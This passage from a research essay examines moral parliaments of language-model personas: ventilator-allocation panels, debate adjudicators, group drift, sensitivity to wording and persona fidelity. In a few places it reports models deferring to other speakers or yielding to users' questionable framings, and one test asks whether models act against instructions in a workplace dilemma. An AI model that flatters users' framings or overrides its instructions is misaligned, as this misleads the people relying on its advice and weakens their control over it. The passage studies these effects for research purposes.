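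Replacing the two members took one vote from the lottery, because both had supported it and only one of their replacements did. The lottery regained that vote among the continuing members, as the nurse and the consequentialist switched to it and the virtue ethicist switched away. If the continuing members had voted as they did in the first debate, the second panel would have given the lottery three votes, dynamic prognosis two and one-shot allocation one. The lottery would still have come first, but without a majority.

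Deleting any single ballot from either debate also leaves the lottery in front. This test assumes the remaining members would have voted the same way, which may be wrong when delegates debate. The legal adviser argued that no English legal authority supports withdrawing treatment solely to give it to another patient, and Zohny thinks this probably influenced both the nurse and the consequentialist. If it did, the second debate might have gone differently without the legal adviser. If those two members had gone back to favouring dynamic prognosis, that policy and one-shot allocation would have had two votes each, and the lottery one.

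The lottery and one-shot allocation are also similar policies. Both rank patients by their initial prognosis, and they differ mainly in how they handle ties for the last ventilator. The lottery's wording doesn't mention withdrawal, but several personas in each debate supported the lottery because they thought it ruled out taking a ventilator from one patient to help another. The first panel opposed such reallocation 4 to 2, and the second opposed it 6 to 0. The departing members and their replacements all opposed it, so the whole change came from the nurse and the consequentialist, who stayed on the panel and switched sides.

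Zohny concludes that the perspectives on a panel "can materially change the outcome even when the factual inputs remain constant". Both panels recommended the same policy, so this is true only if the outcome includes the coalition and its reasons. A hospital board might well care about the reasons, since it has to defend its policy to patients and courts.

The written scenario stayed the same in both debates, but the consequentialist's estimates of the outcomes changed. In the first debate, it estimated that dynamic prognosis would save six to nine more people than policies that never reassess patients. In the second, it estimated that the lottery would reduce the number of direct survivors by less than 2%, which is about one person at most if the estimate covers the scenario's 58 patients. It also credited the lottery with about 75 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health)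 for preserving public trust, avoiding lawsuits and keeping staff. Zohny calls this reasoning "adaptively convenient" and notes that the persona never explained how it had quantified these benefits. The consequentialist may therefore have changed its vote because its estimates changed, rather than because the new members raised a moral consideration it had missed.

### What one debate per panel can show

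Each panel debated only once, at a setting that lets the model's answers vary from run to run. If the first panel would choose the lottery in 90% of debates and the second in 60%, both would choose it 54% of the time. A shared winner is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is stable. The three changed votes are equally hard to interpret, because the nurse might have switched sides if the first panel had debated again with the same members. Zohny acknowledges that two debates are too few to establish how consistent the outcomes are.

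In another simulated panel, from *Consistent but Biased* (2026), seven agents played a spine surgery department and discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. When the chair had no persona, the panel reached the same ruling in all three runs for only half of the cases. That figure may not carry over to a debate about ventilators, but it suggests that a few changed votes between two single debates could easily be due to chance.

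ADEPT also holds only one ballot, at the end of the debate, so the votes cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) tests simulated juries with the plot of the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually wins over the other eleven. It describes current systems of multiple language models as lacking cases where a minority persuades a majority. The legal adviser may still have persuaded the nurse and the consequentialist, since winning over two others is easier than winning over eleven. A ballot before the debate would have provided much better evidence.

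### Changing the judge or the procedure

Some experiments keep the debaters the same and change how the debate is decided. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, had two personas debate whether free will exists. The Empiricist relied on observation and experiment, while the Supernaturalist believed in a non-physical mind. In each of five rounds, the debaters challenged each other's claims, and an adjudicator scored every challenge and reply from 0 to 1. A challenge succeeded if it outscored the reply by a set margin and failed if the reply outscored it by that margin. Otherwise, the adjudicator left the exchange unresolved.

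Giovannelli and Kent ran ten debates under each of three standards, always starting from the same beliefs. One adjudicator judged by logic, including how well the evidence supported a claim. Another judged by deontological ethics, and the third gave the two equal weight. The table also shows the average final strength of each debater's position, from 0 to 1, which depends on how many claims the debater still holds and how well supported they are.

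| Adjudicator's standard | Empiricist's wins | Supernaturalist's wins | Unresolved exchanges | Final strength (Empiricist, Supernaturalist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 8 | 2 | 7.8% | 0.46, 0.35 |
| Logic and ethics equally | 10 | 0 | 11.8% | 0.49, 0.37 |
| Deontological ethics | 2 | 9 | 73.2% | 0.52, 0.52 |

(The wins in the last row add up to 11, presumably because a tie counts as a win for both debaters.)

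The logic adjudicator repeatedly upheld the complaint that the Supernaturalist had no evidence for a non-physical mind. The ethics adjudicator instead rewarded the Supernaturalist for treating free will as a precondition of moral responsibility. The Supernaturalist did no better when ethics had half the weight than when it had none, so the result did not change gradually, and the ethics weight at which it flips must be above 50%.

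This reversal is weaker than the number of wins suggests. The debaters mostly argued about logic and evidence, so the ethics adjudicator had little to judge and left nearly three quarters of the exchanges unresolved. Changing the standard removed the Empiricist's advantage but gave the Supernaturalist only a narrow lead in the rest, and both positions ended up equally strong.

An adjudicator is more like an aggregation rule than a delegate, because it determines how arguments turn into a result. The experiment therefore gives some support to Rethink Priorities' view that the rule matters at least as much as which theories are seated. The support is indirect, because the debaters represented views about knowledge rather than ethical theories and were not choosing between actions.

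The chair of the spine surgery panel has even more power, because it ends the discussion with a ruling. *Consistent but Biased* varied only the chair's persona. An avoidant chair ordered immediate surgery in 2% of runs and an autocratic one in 93%, compared with 57% for a chair with no persona. These personas are leadership styles, not moral theories, but the range suggests that one persona can matter a great deal if it controls the decision. No member of an ADEPT panel has that much control, because all six votes count equally.

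The same two chairs also made the panel look more reliable. All three runs of a case agreed in 85% to 90% of cases, up from 50%. But a chair that orders surgery 93% of the time would do so in all three runs about 80% of the time even if it ignored the patient's condition. After correcting for chance, agreement between runs was no better than before. A panel's consistency is therefore informative only if its verdicts also vary from case to case.

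Procedure can also determine whether delegates agree. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), three agents representing different stakeholders debated five scenarios. When they had to choose from a fixed list of actions, all three agreed in 6% of debates. Letting them propose their own actions raised this only to 9%. In another version, a moderator combined the changes they had asked for into a single proposal, which each agent had to accept or reject, and all three agreed in 95% of debates. Some of that increase may come from the pressure of a yes-or-no vote, since accepting a compromise is easier than preferring it to every alternative.

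ADEPT's personas could vote only on a fixed list of options. In the first debate, this excluded the nurse's suggestion to try treatment for five to seven days before considering withdrawal, and the disability-rights advocate's proposal to recalibrate the prognosis scores and rely mainly on a lottery. Newberry and Ord's delegates can introduce new options and trade support across several decisions, so the ventilator debates are weak evidence about how stable their parliament would be.

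### Adding a member

Giovannelli and Kent also added a third debater, a Phenomenologist, who reasons from first-person experience. With the adjudicator that weighed logic and ethics equally, the original debaters' final beliefs then varied less from run to run than they had in two-way debates. Giovannelli and Kent attribute this to the Phenomenologist's different way of challenging the others. But each debater now faced two challengers instead of one, and up to twice as many challenges, so a second Empiricist might have had a similar effect.

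A much larger experiment found no detectable effect from an extra member. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, had language models draft constitutions for an imagined community of AI agents. They ran 40 sessions with six families of models, with one model playing every role in a session. The regular debaters were an Idealist, a Pragmatist, a Libertarian, a Communitarian and a Global Digital Rights Expert. Half the sessions added an authoritarian opponent called the Hegemon. The debaters proposed articles, responded to one another's and made final arguments. A neutral Secretary then wrote a draft, and the debaters voted on each clause.

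Ricaud and Galushko sorted the resulting 627 clauses into 11 themes, such as due process and data sovereignty. The mix of themes was statistically indistinguishable with and without the Hegemon. In two model families, Mistral and Elephant Alpha, the Hegemon was meant to be an adversary but voted for every clause, and its first proposals resembled those of the other personas, so these sessions are weak evidence of what a real opponent would do. But the Hegemon opposed about 94% of clauses in the sessions run with a model from Z-AI, and the families where it did act as an adversary also showed no effect on the mix of themes.

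The Hegemon's weak voting power doesn't explain the result. Ricaud and Galushko point out that one vote out of six cannot defeat a clause, but the themes they analysed came from the Secretary's draft, which was written before the vote. The Hegemon could influence that draft only through its proposals and arguments, and per session it was about as successful as most other members. It supplied 7% of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a debater, while most of the others supplied about 15% each but attended twice as many sessions. Themes may be too coarse to detect its influence, since a clause about governance belongs to the same theme whether it concentrates power or limits it.

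The Digital Rights Expert supplied 36% of the traceable clauses. Ricaud and Galushko attribute this to alphabetical order, which put the expert's file first, so the expert made the first proposals in every session. The expert was also the only regular debater with a collection of documents to consult, so speaking order may not be the whole explanation. An experiment that adds or removes personas needs to randomise who speaks first, because otherwise removing the first speaker would also change the order of the debate.

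A panel's mix of members can also affect which side gives way. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked panels of three to seven judges to decide between true and false claims about science and technology after reading a debate. In uniform panels, minority judges who started with the correct belief often gave it up, and did so more often than minority judges who started with the wrong belief corrected theirs. In diverse panels, the reverse was true. If moral debates work similarly, replacing one persona could change how readily the others yield, even if the newcomer's own vote makes no difference.

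### What a decisive experiment would need

None of these experiments removes each ethical theory in turn and then repeats the debate many times. A decisive test would have to do both across many dilemmas.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 657 pairs of dilemmas to personas for utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and contractualism. Each pair presents the same choice in two ways, so that doing nothing has opposite results. In one version of a typical case, a friend is waiting for permission to put down a badly injured deer. In the other, the friend will put it down unless someone intervenes. A persona that recommends doing nothing both times is favouring inaction rather than a particular outcome for the deer.

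At least two personas consistently favored opposite outcomes in only 218 of the pairs (33%). In the rest, the personas agreed or at least one changed its preferred outcome with the wording, so changing the roster is less likely to change a verdict for moral reasons. An experiment limited to the 218 contested pairs would exaggerate how much the roster usually matters. The contested pairs are also harder to test. When Lee and colleagues gave them to eight models without personas, the models recommended inaction in both versions about 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for a sample of the other pairs. Using both versions would help distinguish the effect of removing a theory from the effect of wording.

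Removing a persona takes away its vote, its arguments and one of the speakers at once. To separate these effects, researchers could let the persona speak but not vote in some debates, and vote but not speak in others. They could also replace it with a neutral participant, to keep the number of speakers the same, or with a copy of another persona, to see what happens when the same theory is listed twice. Each persona should vote before and after the debate, as Carro and colleagues' judges did, so that researchers don't credit the legal adviser with persuading a nurse who already favoured the lottery.

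The number of repetitions needed depends on the size of the effect the researchers want to detect. Distinguishing a panel that chooses an option 90% of the time from one that chooses it 60% of the time takes about 30 debates with each, assuming the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing 70% from 60% takes about 350 with each. A test of five theories needs six panels, one with all the theories and five that each omit a different one. With 30 debates per panel on each of 100 dilemmas, that makes 18,000 debates. If each persona votes, speaks twice and votes again, the models would produce 300,000 responses. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 judgments by language models, so the test would be about four times as large, before adding the extra conditions.

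The scenario should also fix the important facts. Otherwise, a consequentialist could again estimate that a policy saves nine lives in one debate and only one in another, and the researchers would not know whether the roster or the estimate had changed its vote. Once the facts are fixed, the researchers could vary the survival rate to see whether that changes the verdict more often than removing a theory does. Repeating the test with several models would show whether the result depends on which model plays the personas.

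The ballots need to contain more than a first choice. If every persona scores all the options and marks which ones it finds permissible, researchers can apply My Favourite Option, a Borda vote, expected choiceworthiness and maximin to the same ballots, and change the theories' weights without running new debates. ADEPT's ballots name only one policy each, so nobody can work out whether one-shot allocation would have won a Borda vote. Bargaining would require separate debates, because delegates may argue and vote differently when they can trade support or expect a lottery to decide. Researchers could then compare how often removing a theory changes the winner with how often changing the rule does, the point on which Zohny and Rethink Priorities disagree.

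Studies of these panels should report the results for each dilemma separately. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), four models seemed to have a stable ranking of moral principles when the researchers averaged their answers across severity levels and presentation orders. The ranking disappeared when the researchers looked at each set of cases separately. An average could also hide an effect of the roster. If removing the deontologist made panels more willing to act in half of the dilemmas and less willing in the other half, the overall rate of action might not change.

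## Whether a language-model delegate speaks for its theory

Changing a delegate's label from "deontologist" to "utilitarian" changes which theories are seated only if the model then reasons as a utilitarian would. The model may instead give much the same answers under every label. Its answers may also drift during a debate for reasons unrelated to any theory, and researchers may then attribute to a new member a change that would have happened anyway. Several recent studies bear on both problems, although most used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

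### Groups that shift with no change of members

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared how six models judged moral dilemmas alone and in groups of two or three. Each group consisted of copies of one model, with no ethical theories assigned. In many of the dilemmas, someone harms one person to benefit others, and the models rated that decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The groups talked for six rounds with instructions to seek a consensus, and then each member gave a private rating.

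When the harm was direct, such as pushing someone to his death to save five others, all six models rated it more acceptable after a discussion. Group discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 shifted most, while GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three.

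One of the published discussions shows how this can happen. The agents considered a wartime case in which an enemy doctor plans a fatal experiment on one of a parent's two children and will use both if the parent refuses to choose. The first agent rated choosing a child at 2. The second put more weight on the coercion and gave it 3. The first then moved to 4, the second moved to 5 after introducing the idea of "moral resilience", and the first followed. Each treated the other's slightly higher rating as a reason to raise its own, so both ended above their opening ratings instead of splitting the difference.

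Human groups also become more utilitarian after discussion, and Keshmirian and colleagues cite evidence that this is because they become more sensitive to consequences. The reasons seemed to vary between models. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when the benefits were large. Groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which no utilitarian would endorse. "Utilitarian" may therefore describe the groups' ratings better than their reasoning.

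In a poster on the same project, Keshmirian and colleagues describe telling agents to reason in a deontological, utilitarian or neutral style. Pairs of deontologists moved towards utilitarian ratings during the discussion, by an estimated 0.377, while pairs with one deontologist and one utilitarian moved away from them, by 0.323. Replacing the utilitarian in a mixed pair with a second deontologist would therefore make the pair move towards utilitarian ratings instead of away from them, the opposite of what one would expect.

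Starting ratings may explain part of this. Two deontologists probably begin with low ratings, which have more room to rise than to fall, and the average rating of a mixed pair falls if the utilitarian concedes more than the deontologist. A result for two utilitarians would help show whether pairs with extreme views simply become more moderate, but the poster doesn't give one.

Such shifts make roster experiments harder to interpret, because the difference between two panels combines the effect of their members with the effect of talking. The seeding results suggest that even the direction of the shift depends on who is talking, so researchers probably can't cancel it out by comparing panels that have debated for equally long. The shift also depends on the models, since pairing two different models reversed its usual direction and pairing models of different sizes made it larger. Researchers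 would need to measure the shift separately for each roster, for example by having each persona judge a case alone, then debate it with a copy of itself, and then with its rivals.

### How much the format and the model contribute

Two models with no assigned theories can also reach different verdicts depending on how they take turns. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes. The researchers chose the disputes that had most divided members of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one format, two models answered at the same time. If they disagreed, they read each other's answers and answered again, for up to four rounds.

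GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict in this format. When it debated Gemini, it changed its initial verdict in 0.6% of disputes, while Gemini changed its own in 41.2%. The two had initially disagreed in only 46.4% of disputes, so Gemini changed its verdict in almost nine out of ten disagreements. When Claude debated GPT-4.1, Claude changed its verdict in 28.2% of disputes and GPT-4.1 in 3.1%. Claude and Gemini changed about equally often against each other (34.1% and 33.3%). If GPT-4.1 had played a deontologist and Gemini a utilitarian, deontology might have looked far more persuasive than it was.

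GPT-4.1 was much more likely to match the other model's verdict when the models answered in turn. The two agreed in the opening round in 66.1% of disputes when they answered simultaneously, nearly 90% when Claude went first, and only about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that each earlier speaker in a round multiplied the odds of GPT-4.1 choosing the same verdict by 9.2, and the odds of Claude doing so by 1.03. A panel of GPT-4.1 personas that speak in turn could therefore look united because later speakers follow earlier ones. The researchers ran each debate once, so these averages are more reliable than the result for any single dispute.

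The wording and placement of instructions can affect a model's verdict even without a debate. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave 2,939 posts from the same forum to four models, one at a time, in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They edited the posts without changing the underlying conflict, and for a smaller sample they changed how they asked for the verdict. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

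| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt repeated) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Trivial edits to the post | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| Different narrative point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% |
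| No instructions, only the post | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% |

Persona descriptions often go in the system message, the text that sets up a model before the conversation starts. Moving the same instructions into it changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's. Two roster experiments with the same personas could easily disagree because they placed those personas differently.

The last three rows probably exaggerate the contrast with the first two. The smaller sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so it overrepresented those that blame everyone or no one, which are the most likely to change. The last row is also less reliable because the models gave free-form advice, which another model had to translate into verdicts, and two human annotators agreed on only 66% of such translations. Models that reason at length before answering also changed their verdicts, about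 19% of the time overall.

### What models favour before anyone assigns a theory

A model given a persona already tends to favour some views over others. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 50 dilemmas on which utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics do not all agree. They asked it to choose between two actions without mentioning any theory. Its choices scored 0.586 for virtue ethics and 0.207 for each of the other two, with the three scores adding up to 1.

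The untrained model's lean toward virtue ethics is smaller than its score makes it look, because the scoring formula magnifies differences. For each theory, An and Du calculate how often the model's choices match the theory's. They divide this rate by a constant, take the exponential and rescale the three results to total 1. A model they later trained scored 0.964 for one theory and 0.014 for another. Because two matching rates cannot differ by more than 100 percentage points, those scores imply that the constant is at most about 0.24. The untrained model's choices therefore matched virtue ethics at most about 25 percentage points more often than the other theories. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, decided what each theory recommended, so any mistakes it made about virtue ethics would also affect the result.

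An and Du then tried to train the model towards each theory in turn, rewarding it for choosing the action the theory favoured and, to a lesser extent, for using the theory's vocabulary. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964. The deontological score rose to 0.657 but fell again with further training, and the virtue ethics score never rose above its starting point. An and Du suggest that the model's existing bias made the training ineffective, but a score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement. The same method produced a much more distinctive delegate for utilitarianism than for virtue ethics.

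*Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that Mistral 7B, another small model, also tended to agree with virtue ethics before any ethical training. Two small models are too few to establish a general tendency. If larger models also lean this way, removing a virtue ethicist from a panel may change little, because the remaining delegates would still raise some of the same concerns.

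*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly how a model's own leanings persist, using personas based on social identity. It gave four models 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The personas judged 131 disputes in which human annotators had, on average, blamed both sides equally. With three of the four models, every group of personas blamed the narrator more than the other people involved, and so did the models without a persona. Political ideology and personality had the strongest effects, but they changed how much the personas blamed the narrator on average, not which side they blamed more.

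An average can hide reversals in individual disputes, and Liu and colleagues' personas disagreed often enough to provide cases for the debates in the second half of the study. A utilitarian persona might depart further from a model's default than the persona of a 40-year-old Brazilian does. But the study's personas were quite detailed, and detail alone did not remove the models' shared tendency to blame the narrator.

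### Whether a persona applies its theory consistently

A faithful delegate should give compatible answers when someone asks about the same case in different words. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested this in *Incoherent by Design?* with four situations and three small models. For each situation and theory, they wrote three questions that used the theory's kind of reasoning without naming it. They then translated the answers into formal logic and checked pairs of them for contradictions.

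Contradictions appeared in 9 of 36 pairs of answers for deontology (25%), 7 for utilitarianism (19%) and 3 for virtue ethics (8%). (The paper gives averages of 22% and about 14% for the last two, which do not match its tables.) Contradictions were most common in a deontological case, where they appeared in 7 of the 9 pairs (78%). In that case, a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her late husband, and her child tells her that he is at the shop.

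These rates may overstate the problem. One of the questions about the lie appeals to a universal duty to tell the truth, and another to a duty to protect a vulnerable person. A deontologist would have to decide which duty takes priority, but nobody had told the models to answer as deontologists. The paper's worked example of a contradiction is also unconvincing. Someone could easily accept both answers, since one makes the morality of the lie depend on motives and consequences, and the other requires the child to weigh honesty against harm and consider the long-term effects. The study is better evidence that models' moral explanations change with the question than that personas stop following their theories.

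Training can make a model more consistent without making its judgments better. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a small Gemma model argue about dilemmas from classic novels under five ethical frameworks, including Kantian deontology and utilitarianism. The model compared its own arguments in pairs and received rewards for those it judged better. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it became more likely to accept a user's framing of a problem.

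The model's style also changed in much the same way under all five frameworks, with "must" and "should" becoming more frequent. Its use of Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand when it argued as a Kantian. Confident, consistent arguments are therefore weak evidence of fidelity to a theory, though the common style doesn't prove that the five personas reached the same verdicts.

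### How two errors can hide each other

Delegates that share a model may agree more easily than real adherents of their theories would, because they have the same leanings and some models readily adopt a verdict that another speaker has just given. An experiment with such delegates will tend to understate how much the roster matters, because replacing one of them changes the verdict too little. This easier agreement may partly explain why two or more of Lee and colleagues' ethical personas consistently favoured opposite outcomes in only a third of the pairs of dilemmas.

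Random variation has the opposite effect. An experimenter who runs each panel only once, as in the ventilator debates, may mistake chance differences for effects of the roster.

The two errors can cancel out and produce a figure that is roughly right by accident. Suppose that removing a theory would change the verdict of a panel of faithful delegates in 30% of dilemmas, but a shared model halves this to 15%. Suppose also that each dilemma has two options, and that in any one debate a panel has a 10% chance of departing from its usual verdict. Two debates by the same panel would then end differently 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If a researcher ran one debate with the theory and one without it, the proportion of dilemmas with different verdicts would be

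0.15 × 0.82 + 0.85 × 0.18 ≈ 0.28

The 28% result is close to the true 30%. If the researcher ran every debate many times and compared the panels' usual verdicts, the estimate would fall to 15%. Removing the noise would make the estimate more precise but less accurate, because the error from the shared model would remain.

### Fuller descriptions, repeated runs and expert review

Defenders of persona panels can reply that these are faults of early experiments. Researchers could describe each theory more fully, run each debate many times and ask experts to check the arguments. Some evidence supports each remedy.

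The best evidence for fuller descriptions comes from Del Pinal and colleagues, who wrote a set of principles for each of four outlooks, including consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. They had a larger model rewrite answers to harmful requests to fit each set, then trained copies of Mistral 7B on the rewritten answers and asked each copy whether it endorsed 360 statements about ethics. Training on consequentialist answers made the model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, and training on deontological answers did the reverse. The expected profiles also appeared when the ethical examples were all about harassment or all about illegal acts, so the models had learned more than how to respond to particular topics.

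This is encouraging, but the models were agreeing with general statements, such as that there is a duty to follow moral rules whatever the consequences. A model could endorse that statement and still abandon a moral rule in a hard case. The profiles also came from training, whereas most persona panels rely on a description in the prompt, which may have a shallower effect. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told their debaters to emphasise empathy and understanding, the models appealed to that value 20–40% more, but the pattern of the debates stayed largely the same.

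Averaging repeated runs is an effective way to reduce random variation. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models answer a 30-item moral questionnaire as each of 100 personas, ten times per question, on a scale from 0 to 5. When a model answered the same question as the same persona, the typical standard deviation of its answers was about 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 for the noisiest models. The standard deviation between different personas' average answers was between 0.66 and 1.04, so even in the noisiest models, differences between personas were at least twice as large as the random variation. Averaging ten runs would reduce a standard deviation of 0.3 to about 0.1. These results come from individual answers at a low-randomness setting. Debates could vary more, since a small difference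 in an early speech can affect every later reply.

Repetition doesn't help with the effects of wording, however. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) placed nine frontier models in three simulated workplace dilemmas, one of which was whether to stop a chemical leak against instructions. They wrote five paraphrases of each dilemma at each of five levels of severity, and ran every version 100 times. With the severity fixed, paraphrasing changed how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points. An experimenter who ran only one of those paraphrases would have found an almost perfectly stable verdict, but a different paraphrase might have produced the opposite one. Roster experiments therefore need to run each debate several times and in several wordings.

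There is less evidence on expert review. In the study of group discussions, an ethics expert rated a small sample of the models' arguments, and a judge model rated a larger one. Both found the arguments coherent and consistent with the models' scores. In a separate check on about 1% of the outputs, Keshmirian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between the models' scores and people's ratings of how utilitarian the arguments were, so the two shared only about a third of their variation. These checks can show whether an argument fits its score. To find out whether a deontologist would accept the argument as her own, researchers would need deontologists as reviewers, ideally reading the persona's arguments mixed with those of real deontologists without knowing which were which.

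Such reviewers might also notice a leaning that all the delegates share, which repeated runs would not remove. Another remedy is to give the delegates different underlying models. But even without personas, pairs of the four models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study gave the same verdict on only about 71% of posts on average. If each theory always had the same model, replacing a delegate would also replace its model, and researchers could not tell which replacement had changed the verdict. They could avoid this by rotating the models so that each one speaks for every theory in turn.

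## What kind of objectivity such a verdict can claim

Even if every delegate represented its theory faithfully, a parliament's verdict would depend on which theories had delegates. That matters to anyone who hopes machines can give impartial moral advice.

*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software that would gather the relevant facts and tell people which option best fits their moral principles. The software is modelled on Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. It would favour no person or interest unless its user told it to. It would have no emotions, and it would always give the same advice for the same principles and facts.

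Its advice would take the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this", so its verdicts would differ from person to person, unlike those of Firth's observer. A Catholic and a utilitarian could each have their own version, within limits set by a panel of moral experts, such as a ban on advising people to kill or steal.

Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, similarly suggested that a machine could serve as Smith's impartial spectator, the imagined onlooker whom people consult when they judge their own conduct. Tomczak thinks the machine would be more impartial and know more about the world. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, report that theorists still expect artificial advisers to be more consistent, impartial and rational than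 human ones. They also report the criticism that this expectation assumes stable, universal moral principles, although people's values change with experience and culture. Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* includes the objection that AI systems share many human biases and could amplify them.

Consistency can also make an adviser look more impartial than it is. In an example from *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), Grok 4.6 told both a user who leaned towards cancelling student debt and a user who leaned against it that governments should not do it. Both answers were rated +4.0 for leaning towards the model's own opinion. The model treated the two users alike, but it took one side of a political dispute both times. A moral parliament seems to offer a remedy, because it gives the opposing views seats.

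### The argument from dependence

A critic could reply that the parliament only hides the bias in its roster of theories. The critic would argue that the verdicts are not objective, because they vary with the roster and no roster is privileged.

The critic's premise that verdicts vary with the theories seated is true of some parliaments and some decisions. Across the three healthcare budgets, removing one of the six worldviews changed the winner in 6 of 18 cases under expected choiceworthiness and in 3 of 18 under the Borda vote. Only one of those nine changes concerned the COVID budget. In a moral marketplace without contracts, removing a small theory can move only a small part of the budget. The critic therefore has to make the argument separately for each verdict.

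The premise that no roster is privileged has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading, that no roster is better than any other, is false. If Kira forgets to list Animal Welfare, the shorter roster represents her beliefs less accurately than the full one. The weak reading is that no single roster is best. This is plausible for a hospital or a government, whose members have different credences. It is less plausible for one person, whose own credences determine most of her roster, though she may be unsure whether she gives a theory 10% or 15%. The critic needs only two equally defensible rosters that give different verdicts on the case at hand.

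A moral parliament's verdict can depend on which theories are seated without being a matter of opinion. A train may move at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform and at zero relative to a seated passenger, and each figure is correct for its reference point. Similarly, vaccine outreach wins a Borda vote among Clatterbuck and colleagues' six worldviews, and anyone can check the sum. Giubilini and Savulescu can defend their adviser in the same way, because its advice is presented only as following from the user's principles.

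The comparison with speed fails, however. A simple formula converts a speed relative to the platform into one relative to the passenger, so both figures describe the same motion, but no formula converts the verdict of a mostly utilitarian parliament into that of a mostly Kantian one. A health authority also wants to know what to fund, and it can't learn that from a list of what follows from each roster. The critic's argument therefore fails against a verdict stated with its roster, but succeeds against anyone who omits the roster and presents the verdict as what morality requires.

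### Four meanings of "objective"

In the strongest sense, a moral verdict is objective if it is true whatever anyone thinks or feels about it. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, which holds that there are objective moral truths, and 26% favoured anti-realism. No parliament can meet this standard if the anti-realists are right, and if the realists are right, a parliament's verdict may be true, but the vote does not make it true. The parliament is also meant to find a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know the truth, which is a slightly different aim. Kira may be wise to order the curry even if Human Welfare is correct and the pie is the right dinner.

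A verdict can also be objective in the sense that it stays the same across all reasonable rosters of theories. Any kind of parliament could meet this standard on some questions. Researchers can test a calculated parliament by changing the weights and repeating the sum, but testing a panel of language models requires many new debates. A parliament can easily meet the standard for bad reasons, however, since one that always chose the first option on the agenda would reach the same verdict under every roster.

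Something close to this happened when De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave their small model four example answers before asking about ambiguous moral choices. Reversing the order of the options then changed its verdict in only 2.1% of cases, down from 14.3%. But with the same examples, the model accepted a questionable framing in 29% of posts asking for advice, up from 5.2%. It also judged 32 of 587 easy cases impossible to resolve, compared with 5 before.

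Objectivity can also mean an impartial procedure that gives no theory an advantage for irrelevant reasons, such as the size of its units, how many versions of it are listed or its place in the speaking order. Among the theories that have seats, the moral marketplace meets this standard fairly well, and so does Nash bargaining with credences as exponents if the disagreement point is fair. Expected choiceworthiness meets it only if there is a defensible common scale. Panels of language models also need controls for any bias the models have towards particular theories before the debate begins.

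Other designs give one theory priority from the start. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (Richter, 2026) discusses a moral reasoning program in which deontology overrides consequentialism when new evidence reveals a duty. The program can revise its recommendation, but it has no way to question the priority its designers gave deontology. A parliament at least lets the theories compete, although whoever chooses the rule still has great influence.

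A verdict is objective in the least demanding sense if other people can check the record and rerun the procedure. Calculated parliaments can fully meet this standard. Clatterbuck and colleagues published their weights and shares, so readers can work out what would have happened without Social Engineer. A person's private parliament meets the standard only if she writes down her credences and the rule she used.

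Panels of language models can come close. Zohny's software stores every prompt, reply and vote, and keeps the personas in text files that anyone can edit. Giovannelli and Kent made the adjudicator's ethical framework an explicit setting, so others can change it and compare the results. This improves on ordinary chatbots, whose ethical assumptions, Richter notes, usually remain implicit. But a rerun may produce different speeches, and once a company withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the debate exactly.

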